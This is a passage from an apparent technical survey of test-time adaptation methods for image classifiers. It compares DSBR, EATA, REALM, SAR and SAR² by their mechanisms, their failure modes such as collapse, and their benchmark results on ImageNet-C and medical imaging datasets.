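In the displaced toy model, this reverses the direction of the first step. The weighted upward pushes on b total 0.07 and the downward ones 0.05, so b rises toward its correct value. DSBR gives more influence to the inputs that the model still assigns to the under-predicted class, and nearly all of these assignments are correct in the toy model. It does this without identifying which predictions are wrong.

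A batch of 64 images is too small to estimate how often a model predicts each of 1,000 classes. DSBR therefore keeps a running average of each class's share of the predictions, starting from equal shares. After each batch, the new average is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the shares in that batch, with α set to 0.9 or 0.99. Without the running average, every image would get the same weight when the batch size is one, and DSBR would reduce to Tent with a smaller loss.

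On medical images, Nielen and colleagues report these balanced accuracies for ResNets, where class imbalance is the largest ratio between the most and least common class in any part of the dataset:

| Dataset | Class imbalance | Source model | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (lymph nodes) | 1.0 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Histopantum (tumors in four organs) | 1.7 | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
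| MammoBench (mammograms) | 5.2 | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| GliomaMRI (brain scans) | 28.3 | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

On Camelyon, Tent improved accuracy on some pairs of hospitals but fell to about 50% on many others, and its average obscures these collapses. DSBR did not collapse on any pair. DSBR's average gain across the four datasets was 2.6 points with vision transformers, compared with 4.2 with the ResNets.

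DSBR hardly changed how well the models rank the classes. Over the four datasets, AUROC rose by an average of 0.2 points for both types of network. On Camelyon, the ResNets' AUROC rose from 97.0% to 98.8%, while their balanced accuracy rose by nine points. As expected from correcting a displacement, DSBR mainly moved images there to the correct side of the boundary.

The results on ImageNet-C at severity 5 cover four kinds of stream. The unadapted accuracy was 31.4% for the ResNet-50 with group normalization and 39.8% for the vision transformer (ViT). DSBR used an α of 0.99 here:

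| Stream | ResNet-50, Tent | ResNet-50, DSBR | ViT, Tent | ViT, DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time | 32.2% | 49.7% | 51.9% | 64.9% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 32.1% | 43.0% | 33.1% | 60.9% |
| One image per batch | 30.8% | 41.6% | 51.7% | 58.2% |
| Each batch dominated by one class | 30.3% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 56.2% |

DSBR was more accurate than Tent throughout this table, but it did not always beat other methods. With one image per batch, DeYO was more accurate than DSBR on both networks. When one class dominated each batch, ROID, which also adjusts predictions to the estimated mix of classes, reached 86.4% on the vision transformer but only 2.7% on the ResNet. DSBR was sensitive to α on these streams. With α at 0.9, its accuracy on the vision transformer was 42.2%, well below Tent's.

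### When the classes really are uneven

DSBR treats over-prediction as a sign of error, but a class may be common in the predictions because it is common in the data. In a screening program, 85% of tissue images might actually be normal. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that without labels, a model's skewed predictions look the same whether they result from collapse or from the data. Niu and colleagues similarly object to earlier methods that push the average prediction toward a uniform mix, which they consider unreasonable when the test classes are temporarily imbalanced.

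DSBR imposes a weaker constraint, because it equalizes the influence of the predicted classes rather than their frequency. Suppose the toy model has no displacement, but 85% of inputs are truly negative. Plain entropy minimization would move b down, with average pushes of 0.04 upward and 0.10 downward. DSBR's weights bring both pushes to about 0.07, so they almost cancel and the boundary stays close to its correct position even though the predictions are uneven.

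On real images, class imbalance reduces DSBR's benefit but doesn't remove it. Nielen and colleagues tested DSBR on severely imbalanced versions of ImageNet-C. On the vision transformer, it raised balanced accuracy by 14 points, compared with 25 on the balanced data. Tent's gain also fell, from 12 points to 6, so imbalance seems to make adaptation harder in general. On the ResNet, with α at 0.9, DSBR's lead over Tent shrank from 16.6 points to 3.7.

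The medical results are consistent with this. DSBR gained most on Camelyon, the only balanced dataset, and least on GliomaMRI, the most imbalanced. Nielen and colleagues attribute the small gain on GliomaMRI to a weak source model, which had only 43% accuracy on three classes. The data do not show whether the weak model or the class imbalance explains the small gain.

There is also some evidence that correcting skewed predictions can help even when the data really are skewed. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* describes a method that resets a model when its predictions become too skewed. Lowering the threshold for resetting caused more resets of models that had not collapsed, yet accuracy improved. The paper's explanation is that skewed predictions bias the model's updates whatever causes the skew, so interrupting them limits the damage.

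## Filtering samples by entropy: EATA

EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation), an older and widely used method, leaves out the images on which the model is least certain, whereas DSBR keeps every image in the update and changes how much each predicted class counts. Niu and colleagues proposed EATA in 2022. It adjusts the same scales and shifts as Tent, but it weights images by their entropy, skips redundant ones and penalizes changes to parameters that matter on clean images. Niu and colleagues call the version without the penalty ETA.

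Other methods have since adopted the entropy threshold. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, from July 2026, still selects its images with a fixed entropy threshold and one other check.

### The threshold and the weight

EATA compares the entropy H of each prediction with a threshold

E₀ = 0.4 ln C

where C is the number of classes. The threshold is 2.76 nats for a thousand classes and 0.92 nats for ten. Images at or above it contribute nothing to the update. Niu and colleagues call the images below it reliable samples, and EATA multiplies the entropy loss of each one by exp(E₀ − H). With a thousand classes, the weights are:

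| Entropy (nats) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2.76 or more | 0 |

An image with an entropy of 0.5 nats therefore counts 7.4 times as much as one with 2.5 nats, whether its prediction is right or wrong.

The two images' gradients differ by less than a factor of 7.4, because plain entropy minimization gives confident predictions very little gradient. Suppose the model spreads the probability outside its top class evenly over the other 999 classes. Without the weight, the gradient on the top logit is about a quarter as large for the image at 0.5 nats as for the image at 2.5 nats. With the weight, it is about twice as large. The weighted gradient is largest at a top probability of about 0.92, compared with 0.57 without the weight. The weight partly corrects the defect that Mummadi and colleagues pointed out.

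The threshold also admits very uncertain predictions, even though EATA calls the samples that pass "reliable". A prediction spread evenly over 15 classes has an entropy of 2.71 nats and passes, although no class has more than 7% of the probability. If one class has most of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over all the others, that class needs about 69% for the image to pass.

### The filter for redundant images

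Two images with similar predictions produce similar gradients, so computing both is partly redundant. EATA keeps a running average of the predictions it has used for updates. After each batch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch average. EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average reaches a cutoff, which is 0.05 for ImageNet.

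Niu and colleagues introduced this filter to save computation, but it also excludes some uncertain predictions that pass the entropy filter. If the running average is spread evenly over a thousand classes, a prediction stays below the cutoff only if its top probability is at least 40%, so the even spread over 15 classes is rejected. The filter also temporarily reduces the influence of over-predicted classes, as DSBR does. Once a class's share of an otherwise even average exceeds about 1.6 times its equal share, EATA skips fully confident predictions of that class.

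### The Fisher penalty

The last component adds a penalty to the loss:

β · Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

Here θ_i is the current value of a scale or shift, θ_i° is its value in the source model, and ω_i measures its importance. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the entropy loss has gradients of equal magnitude for two parameters and one is ten times as important as the other, the penalty lets the more important one move only a tenth as far.

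EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation begins:

1. The source model classifies a set of unlabeled in-distribution images, meaning images that resemble the training data.
2. EATA treats the predicted class of each image as its true label and computes how the loss would change with each scale and shift.
3. It squares these derivatives and averages them over the images. The average is an estimate of the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly the predictions depend on a parameter.

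Unlike Tent, EATA needs some in-distribution images. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 and found that 300 were enough for stable results. They suggest collecting them with existing methods for detecting out-of-distribution data, but if every image in the stream is corrupted, someone must have saved clean ones beforehand.

### Results on one corruption at a time

Niu and colleagues measured what each filter adds by adapting a batch-normalized ResNet-50 to 50,000 images corrupted by Gaussian noise. A backward pass computes the gradient for one image.

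| Method | Error, severity 3 | Backward passes, severity 3 | Error, severity 5 | Backward passes, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 45.3% | 50,000 | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| With entropy filter and weight | 43.0% | 37,943 | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| With both filters | 42.6% | 29,051 | 65.0% | 19,121 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the entropy filter and its weight, while the redundancy filter mainly saves computation. The time saved is modest (full EATA took 102 seconds at severity 5, compared with 113 for Tent) because every image must still pass through the network once before EATA can decide whether to use it, and the selected images pass through it again.

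The experiment does not separate the effect of skipping uncertain images from the effect of giving the others more weight. Every weight is greater than 1, so EATA also takes larger steps than Tent. Niu and colleagues tested the effect of larger steps by running Tent with higher learning rates. At severity 3, quadrupling the rate lowered Tent's error to 43.9%, about halfway to EATA's 42.6%. At severity 5, the same change raised the error to 72.2%, and a tenfold increase raised it to 87.1%. Larger steps alone therefore don't explain the gain under severe noise. Testing the filter without the weights would have shown how much the skipping contributes.

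They chose the factor 0.4 after trying values from 0.2 to 0.55 on Gaussian noise at severity 5, where values between 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. They say a lower threshold left too few images to learn from, and a higher one let in harmful gradients. Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's test corruptions, so this tuning gives EATA a slight advantage on it. They used the same factor for all other data.

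Filtering also helped on those other data. Averaged over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, accuracy was 42.6% with Tent, 48.1% with ETA and 47.8% with EATA. The largest gain was on contrast, where Tent's entropy step had achieved almost nothing, and accuracy rose from 25.1% to 45.0%. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the error was 63.8% for the source model, 57.7% for Tent and 54.5% for ETA. On CIFAR-10-C, the error fell only from 20.2% to 19.4%.

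Filtering does not repair poor batch statistics. When noisy images arrived one at a time, ETA failed just as Tent did, with an accuracy of 0.1%. With the window of earlier images, Tent reached 28.1% and ETA reached 30.8%.

The model still misclassifies many images that pass an entropy threshold. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with true labels for the images selected by DeYO, which combines an entropy threshold with a second test of each prediction. Only 60% to 70% of those predictions were correct. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO used 28% of the images, and the model was right on 15%. If both percentages refer to the whole test set, about half of the selected predictions were correct. When a changed background makes the model confidently wrong, an entropy filter can even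 select wrong predictions over correct ones. Training also continues to sharpen predictions on the images that pass, and Tan and colleagues later added a correction for the resulting overconfidence in an extension called EATA-C.

### Mixed corruptions and long streams

In the mixed stream described earlier, EATA avoided Tent's collapse:

| Severity | Source model | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
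| 3 | 39.8% | 41.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 2.3% | 26.6% |

EATA's 26.6% is still far below the 47.8% it reached when it adapted to each corruption separately. This test used both filters and the penalty, so it doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse.

Tent also fails when corruptions arrive one after another and the model is never reset. When Niu and colleagues tested this at severity 5, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images declined rapidly after the first three corruption types and eventually reached zero. EATA remained accurate on corrupted images throughout, and its accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original level.

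Accuracy on clean images starts to fall well before such a collapse. Rusak and colleagues used entropy minimization to adapt a ResNet-50 to single corruptions at severity 5, then tested it on clean ImageNet images with the normalization statistics corrected for clean data. Its accuracy had fallen from 74.2% to 68.0% on average.

In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues tested ETA and EATA side by side, which shows the separate effects of filtering and the penalty. One test stream joins the 15 corruptions at severity 5, and they averaged its results over ten orders of the corruptions. The other streams come from the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark. Each has 7.5 million images, and one corruption gradually gives way to the next. Each of CCC's three difficulty levels keeps the source model's accuracy nearly constant.

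| Stream | Source model | New statistics only | Tent | ETA (filters only) | EATA (filters and penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions in sequence | 18.0% | 31.5% | 15.6% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1% | 42.6% | 3.9% | 41.4% | 48.2% |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3% | 27.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 35.4% |
| CCC-Hard | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 8.7% |

On the shorter stream, the filters alone were enough, and adding the penalty lowered accuracy by two points. On CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard, ETA collapsed like Tent, and the model stayed usable only with the penalty. Filtering seems to slow the decline because it removes the most uncertain images from each update, but the remaining errors still accumulate. The penalty limits how far those errors can move the parameters.

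It doesn't always limit them enough. With a vision transformer, EATA raised accuracy on the shorter stream from 40.1% to 44.4% but lowered it on CCC-Medium from 42.0% to 38.5%.

The decline also depends on the classification task. Press and colleagues note in *The Entropy Enigma* that Tent did not lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 data even after 100 million images. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 consecutive batches that cycled through six severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Stability on a ten-class benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will be stable with a thousand classes.

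### The dispute over thresholds

The entropy filter came from a preliminary experiment on Gaussian noise at severity 3. Niu and colleagues sorted the images by entropy, ran Tent on different proportions of them, taken from either the low or the high end, and tested the adapted model on all images. Low-entropy images contributed more than high-entropy ones, and including images with very high entropy lowered accuracy. Results from two other groups seem to count against selecting images this way.

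Rusak and colleagues kept every image and changed the loss. Their robust pseudo-labeling uses hard pseudo-labels with the generalized cross-entropy

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the adapting model gives to the pseudo-label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary −ln p. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, which is less sensitive to wrong labels.

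A 50% confidence threshold hardly changed this method's mean corruption error (49.7 without it, 49.9 with it), but a 90% threshold raised the error to 51.8. In contrast, thresholds helped ordinary hard pseudo-labels.

The formula suggests why. With ordinary hard pseudo-labels, the least confident predictions produce the largest gradients. The robust loss multiplies each gradient by p^q. If q is 0.5, a pseudo-label with a probability of 4% keeps a fifth of its gradient, while one with 81% keeps nine tenths. Because the loss already reduces the influence of uncertain predictions, a threshold has less to add. The experiment tested thresholds on confidence rather than entropy, and a 90% confidence threshold is much stricter than EATA's. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can be unnecessary with a suitable loss, but it does not show that filtering is useless for entropy minimization.

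Rusak and colleagues also compared the methods directly on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| New statistics only | 62.2 |
| Tent | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimization, tuned | 51.6 |
| EATA, without resets | 51.2 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling, tuned | 50.5 |

Rusak and colleagues write that both of their methods outperform EATA, but in these figures only robust pseudo-labeling does. The last three methods differ little and were tested under different conditions. Rusak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data on four held-out corruptions. The EATA figure comes from Niu and colleagues, whose method saw each image once and carried its parameters over from one corruption to the next. Tuning plain entropy minimization still recovered 1.9 of the 2.3 points by which EATA beat Tent, so part of EATA's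 reported advantage may reflect Tent's default settings.

The other challenge is the exclusion experiment by Press and colleagues, which used the same noise and severity as the preliminary experiment. Removing many low-entropy images barely reduced Tent's gain.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain both results. Press and colleagues removed the images with the lowest entropy, which leaves many moderately uncertain ones. They did not test whether the most uncertain images do harm, the claim that justifies EATA's threshold. They also ran 1,000 iterations regardless of how many images remained, so they repeated smaller sets more often. If Niu and colleagues made a single pass, as in their main experiments, smaller sets gave the model fewer updates. Low-entropy images could then be more useful per update, while uncertain ones achieve nearly the same result after enough updates. Press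 and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out images, whereas Niu and colleagues tested on a set that included the images used for adaptation.

To settle the question, one experiment would need to remove each end of the entropy range in turn, keep the number of steps equal, and test every model on the same held-out images. It should include severity 5, because both preliminary tests used severity 3, where the entropy filter and weight lowered the error by 2.3 points, compared with 5.9 at severity 5.

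A fixed threshold is also a weakness because entropy changes as the model adapts. *POEM* (2025) reports that the entropy of some images is above the threshold before an update and below it afterwards. EATA has already skipped these images, although *POEM* describes their gradients as useful.

### Reducing the influence of uncertain images

An entropy threshold can exclude most of the data when the model is uncertain about nearly everything. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) ran EATA on Gaussian noise at severity 5, one image at a time, with a group-normalized ResNet-50. EATA used only about 10,000 of the 50,000 images, and few of those came early in the stream, when adaptation was most needed. If every image in a class has entropy above the threshold, that class never contributes to the updates.

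REALM replaces EATA's entropy threshold with a loss that grows more slowly as entropy rises. Uncertain images still affect the update, but less than they would under Tent. With the initial ImageNet settings in REALM's main formula, an image at EATA's threshold has about two thirds the weight of a zero-entropy image, and one at twice the threshold has about half. REALM also adjusts the shape and scale of this loss during adaptation. It keeps EATA's redundancy filter but omits the Fisher penalty.

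On ImageNet-C at severity 5, again with one image at a time, the unadapted network reached 30.6% accuracy, Tent 21.5%, EATA 36.5% and REALM 37.8%. REALM was more accurate than EATA on 12 of the 15 corruptions. Its advantage was larger on CIFAR-10-C, at 77.5% compared with 73.3%. The advantage also depended on the network. Under Gaussian noise, REALM was five points better than EATA on one vision transformer and 2.5 points worse on another.

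Seto and colleagues found little forgetting even without the penalty. After adaptation to Gaussian noise, REALM's accuracy on clean images fell from 80.0% to 79.6%. Adding the Fisher penalty prevented this drop but lowered accuracy on the noisy images. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the shorter stream in *RDumb*. The REALM experiment used 50,000 images, too few to show whether REALM would collapse over millions of images, as ETA did.

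## Sharpness-aware minimization and resetting: SAR

SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization), which Niu and colleagues published in 2023, keeps EATA's entropy threshold but drops the weights, the redundancy filter and the penalty, so it needs no stored clean images. Instead, it takes gradient steps meant to make the model less sensitive to bad updates, and restores the source model if the adapted model still collapses.

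SAR is for networks with group or layer normalization, because batch normalization works badly on some realistic streams. When all the images of one class arrive before the next class begins, the batch statistics reflect the class as well as the corruption. On class-ordered streams of ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent lowered the accuracy of a batch-normalized ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 2.1%. Group and layer normalization avoid this problem, but they also lose the benefit of recomputing batch statistics on the test data. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that Tent lowered the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 25.1% on shuffled images with one corruption at a time, a setting where Tent works well with batch normalization.

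### Gradients during a collapse

Niu and colleagues tracked the predicted classes and gradient norm of a group-normalized ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it to shuffled images with Gaussian noise. The gradient norm is the length of the vector of derivatives for all adjustable parameters. At severity 3, the predictions remained varied and the norm stayed stable. At severity 5, the norm rose sharply and then dropped to almost zero, and the model began assigning every image to the same class. The collapse began after about 120 of the 780 batches.

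The gradient norm drops to zero because the entropy gradient vanishes when a prediction is certain. A collapsed model's updates are therefore close to zero, and more adaptation can't restore it. The spike is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues concluded that some images with large gradients disrupt the model, but their measurements show only that large gradients accompany the collapse. *Adapt in the Wild*, by several of the researchers behind SAR, notes that the norm climbs continually before the collapse and attributes the collapse to accumulated changes.

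Tent can fail even when source accuracy is not low. Before adaptation, a layer-normalized ConvNeXt correctly classified 58.3% of images with frost and 56.8% of images with altered contrast, both at severity 5. When the images arrived in class order, Tent reduced accuracy on frost to 5.3% but raised accuracy on contrast to 67.6%.

### Clipping gradients and filtering by entropy

If large gradients cause the collapse, the most direct remedy is gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's size before the update. Clipping by value caps each component separately, while clipping by norm scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds the cap. With a cap of 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (1, 1) when clipped by value and (0.6, 0.8) when clipped by norm.

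Niu and colleagues tried clipping gradients by value and by norm on a vision transformer, using a class-ordered stream with shot noise at severity 5. Caps of 0.001 by value and 0.1 by norm prevented collapse but barely improved on the unadapted model's 6.7% accuracy. With caps of 0.005 and 1.0, the model collapsed. SAR averaged 43.1% on this stream, although its runs varied widely.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* suggests that small caps on gradients limit learning and can greatly change the gradient's direction. The direction changes only with clipping by value, because clipping by norm preserves it. The paper's more general objection is that the right cap depends on the network and the type of shift, since gradients differ in scale. Entropy always lies between 0 and ln C for C classes, so an entropy threshold transfers more easily.

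Filtering by entropy removes only some of the large gradients. Niu and colleagues plotted entropy against gradient norm and found images with large gradients on both sides of the threshold. The filter excludes the images above the threshold, including those with small gradients. SAR's sharpness-aware step is meant to limit the damage from the large gradients that remain below it.

### SAR, step by step

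Like Tent, SAR adjusts the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. It leaves those in the deepest layers frozen (the last of four stages in the ResNet, and the last three blocks in the transformer), because changes there affect the model more. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model makes its predictions, and SAR skips every image whose entropy is at or above 0.4 ln C.
2. SAR computes the gradient g of the average entropy of the remaining images.
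3. It shifts the parameters by ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖, where ρ is 0.05. To a first approximation, no other shift of this length raises entropy as much. For g = (3, 4), the shift is (0.03, 0.04).
4. It computes the gradient again at the shifted parameters.
5. It returns to the original parameters and takes a descent step with the second gradient.
6. It updates a running average of the entropy, measured at the shifted parameters, with a weight of 0.9 on the old average and 0.1 on the new value. If the average falls below 0.2 nats, SAR returns all scales and shifts to their values in the source model.

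The second gradient doubles the computation for each image that passes the filter, but few images pass. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the ResNet used 12,710 of 50,000 images, so SAR needed about half as many backward passes as Tent. SAR took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

### What a flat minimum protects

Steps 2 to 5 come from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), where Foret and colleagues used them to train networks on labeled data. In SAR, the sharpness of the entropy E at parameters θ is its largest increase within a distance ρ:

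max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of E(θ + ε) − E(θ)

SAR minimizes the entropy plus this increase, which is the same as minimizing the highest entropy in the neighborhood. Steps 3 and 4 approximate that highest point instead of searching for it. The full gradient would also include a term for how the shift ε changes with the parameters. According to *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022), Foret and colleagues found that dropping this term did not make the method less effective.

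Near a minimum, the loss rises by about half the curvature times the squared distance. An update that moves a parameter 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1. At a flat minimum, an occasional bad gradient should therefore undo little of the earlier adaptation. Niu and colleagues plotted the entropy around the adapted parameters of the vision transformer and found a wider region of low entropy with SAR than with Tent.

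However, predictions in a wide region of low entropy can stay confident when the parameters change and still be wrong. Flatness is more informative with labeled data, where *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes it as a measure of how easily correctly classified images become misclassified when the weights change. Without labels, SAR can't distinguish a stable correct prediction from a stable wrong one. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a finding by Walter and colleagues that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, lie in flat regions where the model is confident. A fully collapsed model is also in such a region, since small parameter changes leave its entropy near zero.

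The displaced toy model from the section on collapse illustrates the limitation. Its entropy falls as the parameter b moves the wrong way. SAR would measure the slope at a slightly higher b, where the slope has the same sign, so the step would still go the wrong way. The entropy filter would not help either. Its threshold for two classes is 0.28 nats, and 57% of inputs pass it and are predicted "negative", while only 2% pass it and are predicted "positive". In a network with thousands of parameters, the second gradient can point in a different direction from the first, so SAR may avoid collapses that Tent would not, but this has to be tested by experiment.

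### What each part adds

Niu and colleagues added the parts of SAR one at a time on class-ordered streams at severity 5. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was:

| Version | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy minimization alone | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and sharpness | 37.0% | 54.5% |
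| With the filter, sharpness and resets | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The third row shows results for the filter without the extra weight on confident images, a setting the EATA experiments did not include. Skipping uncertain images alone raises accuracy by 7.1 points on the ResNet and 5.5 on the transformer.

The averages hide very uneven effects, as a selection of the ResNet's results shows:

| Corruption | No adaptation | Entropy alone | With filter | With filter and sharpness |
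|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9% | 3.2% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| Glass blur | 11.3% | 8.5% | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 49.3% |
| Snow | 40.4% | 17.9% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| Pixelation | 28.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 51.6% |

About nine tenths of the filter's average gain on the ResNet comes from the three noise corruptions. The filter did not improve accuracy on fog and reduced it on glass blur. Adding the sharpness step recovered accuracy on both, and fog alone accounts for more than half of that step's average gain. Where adaptation with the filter already worked, as on Gaussian noise and pixelation, the sharpness step changed accuracy by less than a point. It seems mainly to prevent collapse and does little to improve a run that is already stable. Niu and colleagues did not test it without the filter, so their results don't show whether it could prevent collapse on noise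 by itself.

The sharpness step is not very sensitive to the radius ρ. On the transformer with shot noise, accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 47.7% for ρ from 0.03 to 0.1, but fell to 40.3% at 0.01.

Freezing the deepest layers may matter as much as the named parts of the method. In the main comparison, Tent updated every normalization layer and reached 22.0% on the ResNet's class-ordered streams. The "entropy alone" row above has 24.6%, most likely because the ablation kept SAR's frozen layers throughout. The difference is much larger on a stream that mixes all 15 corruptions, where Tent reached 13.4%, the ablation's entropy-only version 33.5% and full SAR 38.3%. If frozen layers explain this difference, they account for about 20 of the 25 points by which SAR beat Tent there. *Adapt in the Wild* reprints the ablation with Tent's lower figures in the entropy-only rows, which makes the filter's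 contribution look larger.

### When the reset works

The last gain in the transformer's column comes entirely from resets, which raised accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1% and on frost from 22.1% to 48.3%. They did not change accuracy on the other 13 corruptions. According to *Adapt in the Wild*, SAR's reset fired only three times in all the experiments. The third case was apparently the transformer on frost with one image per batch.

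The reset rule detects only extreme certainty. By the bound from the section on collapse, an average entropy of 0.2 nats implies an average top probability of at least 82%. On elastic distortion, the ResNet dropped to 9% accuracy without triggering a reset, probably because it was spreading its predictions over several classes or making them with too little confidence. The running average also delays detection. If it is 2 nats when the model collapses, it takes 22 updates to fall below 0.2, even if every new value is zero.

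With few classes, a fixed threshold could also trigger a reset of a healthy model. An accurate CIFAR-10 classifier can average 98% confidence on clean images, which puts its average entropy below 0.2 nats. Niu and colleagues tested the 0.2 threshold on models with ImageNet's classes, so it would probably need adjusting for problems with fewer classes.

Resets alone do not prevent Tent from losing accuracy. When Niu and colleagues added the same reset rule to Tent on the class-ordered streams, its accuracy on the ResNet rose from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the unadapted model's 30.6%. The rule improved EATA by 1.3 points on the ResNet and not at all on the transformer. A reset comes after the model has already misclassified many images, and the restored model can collapse again. RDumb resets at fixed intervals, so it does not need to detect collapse.

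### Where SAR still fails

The full results for class-ordered streams at severity 5, averaged over repeated runs of SAR, show how much depends on the network:

| Corruption | ResNet-50, no adaptation | ResNet-50, SAR | Transformer, no adaptation | Transformer, SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9% | 33.1% | 9.4% | 46.5% |
| Shot noise | 19.9% | 36.5% | 6.7% | 43.1% |
| Impulse noise | 17.9% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 48.9% |
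| Defocus blur | 19.7% | 19.2% | 29.1% | 55.3% |
| Glass blur | 11.3% | 19.5% | 23.4% | 54.3% |
| Motion blur | 21.3% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 58.9% |
| Zoom blur | 24.9% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 54.8% |
| Snow | 40.4% | 23.9% | 15.8% | 53.6% |
| Frost | 47.4% | 45.3% | 26.3% | 46.2% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 50.1% | 47.4% | 69.7% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 76.2% |
| Contrast | 36.3% | 46.7% | 43.9% | 66.2% |
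| Elastic distortion | 18.7% | 7.1% | 30.5% | 60.9% |
| Pixelation | 28.4% | 52.1% | 44.5% | 69.6% |
| JPEG compression | 52.2% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 66.6% |
| Average | 30.6% | 37.2% | 29.9% | 58.0% |

SAR improved the transformer's accuracy on every corruption, although the transformer started slightly less accurate than the ResNet on average. It reduced the ResNet's accuracy on snow, elastic distortion, frost and defocus blur. Higher starting accuracy did not protect the ResNet on snow, where it started at 40.4% and lost 16.5 points, while the transformer started at 15.8% and gained 37.8 points. At severity 3, SAR raised the ResNet's average accuracy from 54.1% to 59.9%. Frost was the only corruption on which accuracy fell, and the drop was small.

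SAR's advantage over EATA also depends on the network. With one image per batch, EATA was more accurate on the ResNet (36.5% compared with 34.5%), but SAR was more accurate on the transformer (56.3% compared with 46.6%). EATA's threshold in this comparison is uncertain, because Niu and colleagues list it as 0.1 ln C and *Adapt in the Wild* lists it as 0.4 ln C for identical results.

On ImageNet-R, where the style of the images changes instead of their quality, the gains were smaller. With the images in class order, SAR raised the ResNet's accuracy from 40.8% to 42.9% and the transformer's from 43.1% to 52.0%.

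Long streams remain a serious problem for SAR. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) re-ran it on the 15 corruptions and reported an average accuracy of 35.9% when the model was reset before each one. When the model adapted to them in sequence, the average fell to 12.7%, with accuracy below 2% on five of the last six corruptions. EATA averaged 27.3% on the same sequence, perhaps because its penalty keeps the parameters near their original values. *Adapt in the Wild* ran a similar sequence in class order, and the result again depended on the network. SAR's accuracy fell to 27.4% on the ResNet but reached 60.9% on the transformer, higher than when it adapted to each corruption separately.

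### SAR²: looking at the features

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to a method called SAR² by adding two terms to the loss. Both describe the features that the network passes to its final layer. The first, inequity, is the measure of class bias from the section on collapse. If p̄ is the final layer's prediction for the average feature, inequity equals

I = ln C − H(p̄)

Inequity is zero if the average feature favors no class. With three classes, inequity is 0.20 nats when p̄ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 0.99 nats when p̄ = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

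The second term, redundancy, measures how much the individual features duplicate one another. If r_ij is the correlation between features i and j across the inputs, and D is the number of features, then

R = (1 / (D − 1)) · Σ r_ij², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Redundancy is zero if no two features correlate, and D if they all rise and fall together.

Both measures start higher under stronger corruption. Under Gaussian noise, the transformer's redundancy rose by 3.1 from severity 1 to 2, but by 97.9 from severity 4 to 5. During a collapse at severity 5, redundancy stayed level or fell while accuracy improved, then rose sharply, later than inequity did. At severity 3, both stayed within a stable range.

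The initial leaning is also a fairly good predictor of the class a model collapses to. In most of the eight collapses that *Adapt in the Wild* lists, Tent ended up predicting the class that the average feature had favored before adaptation. Impulse noise on the ResNet and snow on the transformer were exceptions. For fog, the class was number 974, which is "geyser" in ImageNet's usual numbering. The same class took over in Nielen and colleagues' fog experiment.

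A small change to the features before adaptation can determine whether Tent collapses. In one experiment, the researchers took a few steps that reduced only inequity and redundancy before Tent adapted the ResNet to a class-ordered stream with Gaussian noise at severity 5. Tent finished at 2.6% accuracy without these steps, 5.1% after two, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. The steps may also have improved the source model directly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the skew.

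### Regularizing one center per class

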